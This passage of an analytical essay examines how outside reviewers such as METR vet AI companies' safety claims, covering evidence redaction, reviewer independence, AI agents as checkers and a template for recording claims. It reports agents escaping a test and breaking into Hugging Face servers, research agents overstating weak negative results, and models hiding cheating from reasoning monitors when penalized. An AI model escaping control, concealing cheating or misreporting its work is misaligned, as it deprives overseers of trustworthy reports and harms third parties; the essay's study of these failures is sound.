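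The table shows that the more evidence a reviewer sees, the less of it the public may get to read, so readers have to rely more on the reviewer's judgement. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes that judgement matter more.

### Who evaluates the evaluators?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has there.

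The charge that METR lacks independence is hard to reconcile with what it published in May and October, since a tame reviewer would probably not have written "far from adequate". The charge that it lacks authority is stronger. Anthropic has given a METR team access much like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says the team has six people and that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. But six people can read only a small part of what Anthropic produces, and publishing a criticism doesn't stop a release.

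Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If investigators published their evidence, other scientists would have to trust them only not to lie, and could reach their own conclusions about everything else. It would then be easier to spot an investigator who was incompetent or too friendly. Companies would also learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which they can't easily do in private for social and legal reasons.

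The Hugging Face report came fairly close to this, although METR did not share its prompts or code. The November assessment fell well short because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. Brinsa complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. A second reviewer with the same access and no connection to the first would partly solve this problem. If both reached the same conclusion separately, the public would have some basis for trusting it even if neither could show its reasons. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but that helps in this way only if they examine the same questions as METR.

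Reviewers also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job.

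The public accounts don't settle who is right. Either way, employees at any AI company now have a reason to hesitate when an evaluator asks them a question. Companies could reduce that hesitation by agreeing in writing with the evaluator beforehand on which subjects staff may discuss and who decides doubtful cases. A company could then still punish a real leak, and an employee who kept to the agreement could prove it.

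### AI agents as checkers

AI agents produced thousands of reproductions of conference papers in the summer of 2026, so they might also be able to vet safety claims. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on a harder task than reproduction. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for experiments and web access. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

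The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Both agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then ruled them out using small datasets they had built by hand or generated artificially. They wrote up these weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

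When an agent checks a safety claim, it is dangerous for it to report "no effect" from an experiment too small to detect one. Such an experiment will usually miss an effect that exists, so the report offers reassurance without evidence.

The agents did better as critics. As instructed, they sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. In dozens of rounds, the self-review never recommended acceptance. That was correct for these papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI reviewers can recognize good work.

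The tests covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Human review is itself not a very demanding standard. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

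Epoch AI, a research group, reported a similar weakness in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. In June, METR (2026) had noticed that Mythos 5 could solve some software tasks that had defeated every public model it had tested, but that it focused on poorly chosen measures of success in an open-ended research task. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results may soon be out of date. For now, they suggest giving agents a test that a person has already specified, and reading the logs as well as the summary.

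Anthropic's search for incidents shows both the value and the limits of such checkers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR.

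Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which were too many for any human team to read. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. But four cases are too few to estimate how many incidents the search would miss, and Claude is related to the models under investigation. Planting a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate. The earlier gap was discovered only because somebody had to prepare the evidence for an outsider.

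### A claim record, filled in

Cotra complains that what AI companies say about loss of control is too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. A short form for recording claims could help. The template below was made for this reference and is not an existing standard. It borrows the advance plan from Marin, the attention to fixed conditions from the tuning playbook, the stated confidence from forum posts and the numbered claims from risk reports. It also adds fields for who has seen the unpublished evidence and which decisions depend on the claim, since both matter for safety.

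The example is the belief that penalizing bad plans in a model's written reasoning removes the bad behaviour. The middle column is a reconstruction of what a careful person might have written in early 2025, before OpenAI published its experiments that March.

| Field | Early 2025 | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | If training penalizes plans to cheat in a model's written reasoning, the model stops cheating | The same |
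| Kind | An observation (fewer written plans), an assumed explanation (the model has given up cheating) and a prescription (penalize the plans) | Only the observation still stands |
| Scope | Unstated; in principle, any model that reasons in writing | Programming tasks at OpenAI; one accidental case at Google |
| Evidence | Bad plans become rarer in the text. No well-known experiment counts the cheating separately | OpenAI trained models with and without the penalty, and some cheating continued unmentioned. In Google's accident, the unmentioned share of shortcuts more than tripled |
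| Unpublished evidence, and who has seen it | Unknown | Training details and transcripts at both companies; outside access not known |
| What would change the verdict | Models that still cheat, judging by their actions, after the plans have gone from the text | Several runs with and without the penalty, on varied tasks, with no rise in hidden cheating |
| Decisions that depend on it | Whether to use the penalty; whether clean reasoning counts as a sign of safety | Whether to keep reasoning out of grading; whether monitors must also check actions |
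| Status | Plausible, untested | Refuted as a general claim. The penalty prevents some cheating and hides some |
| Next review | After the first controlled experiment | When developers change how they train models to reason |

People could have known everything in the middle column at the time, and filling it in would have exposed the gap. To complete the "kind" field, they would have had to separate what models write from what they do. The next fields would then have shown that all the evidence concerned what models write, and that a useful experiment had to count cheating from their actions. An engineer who still wanted to use the penalty would at least have known to measure those actions.

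The right-hand column is also incomplete, because it omits the size of the effect on other kinds of task. The finding by Drori and colleagues about penalties on final answers should have its own record, because adding it here would mix two claims with different evidence.

A correct record doesn't help if nobody applies it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had exposed written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", well over a year after OpenAI's warning. Each record therefore needs a named owner who checks new training runs against it and can delay them.

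### What the paperwork costs

Careful vetting is slow. METR's October review came out more than three months after the July date that the risk report covered, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. A review that slow can't inform a decision about next week's release. A company can open a record on the day it first relies on a claim, with most of the fields marked "unknown", and let the reviewers fill them in. The record would then accurately list the claim as "untested" at release, even though that is uncomfortable.

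Forms also encourage false precision. In its August report, Anthropic uses four lines of evidence to argue that severe, unnoticed misalignment running through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Each alone makes this only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would look reassuring 30% of the time even if the model were badly misaligned. All four would mislead in 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of such cases if they failed independently, but in as many as 30% if they failed for a shared reason. The model's ability to recognize tests might be such a reason, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. Recording a single probability without noting what the lines of evidence have in common would hide the most important uncertainty.

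Secrecy is a harder problem, because a complete record of how a safeguard fails also shows people how to defeat it. The public version might have to say only that a weakness exists, who has examined it and when they will examine it again. That is still more than outsiders usually get, and it lets them notice a missed review. But a company could misuse this exception to hide something merely embarrassing, so the reviewer, rather than the company, should certify that a detail is dangerous.

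Cotra has a more basic doubt, that the science of loss of control is too young for "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't yet make structured, testable claims, and investigators should be thinking up hypotheses and looking for evidence in creative ways. A rigid form could hinder this by steering people towards claims that fit its fields. The reply is that the template also accepts hypotheses, marked "untested", but this works only if people aren't penalised for leaving fields empty. If regulators or managers start to reward complete forms, people will fill in every field whether or not they have the evidence.

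The same pressure could stop people from writing quick informal notes. Much of what researchers know about sparse autoencoders and language-model servers first appeared in posts that could be written in a day, and many of the people who wrote them would not have done so if each post had needed nine fields and a reviewer. So the record should be compulsory only when someone wants to act on a claim and would act differently if it were false. A researcher could still post that a trick worked twice and might work again, but an engineer who wants to rely on that trick to keep a model under control would have to complete the record.
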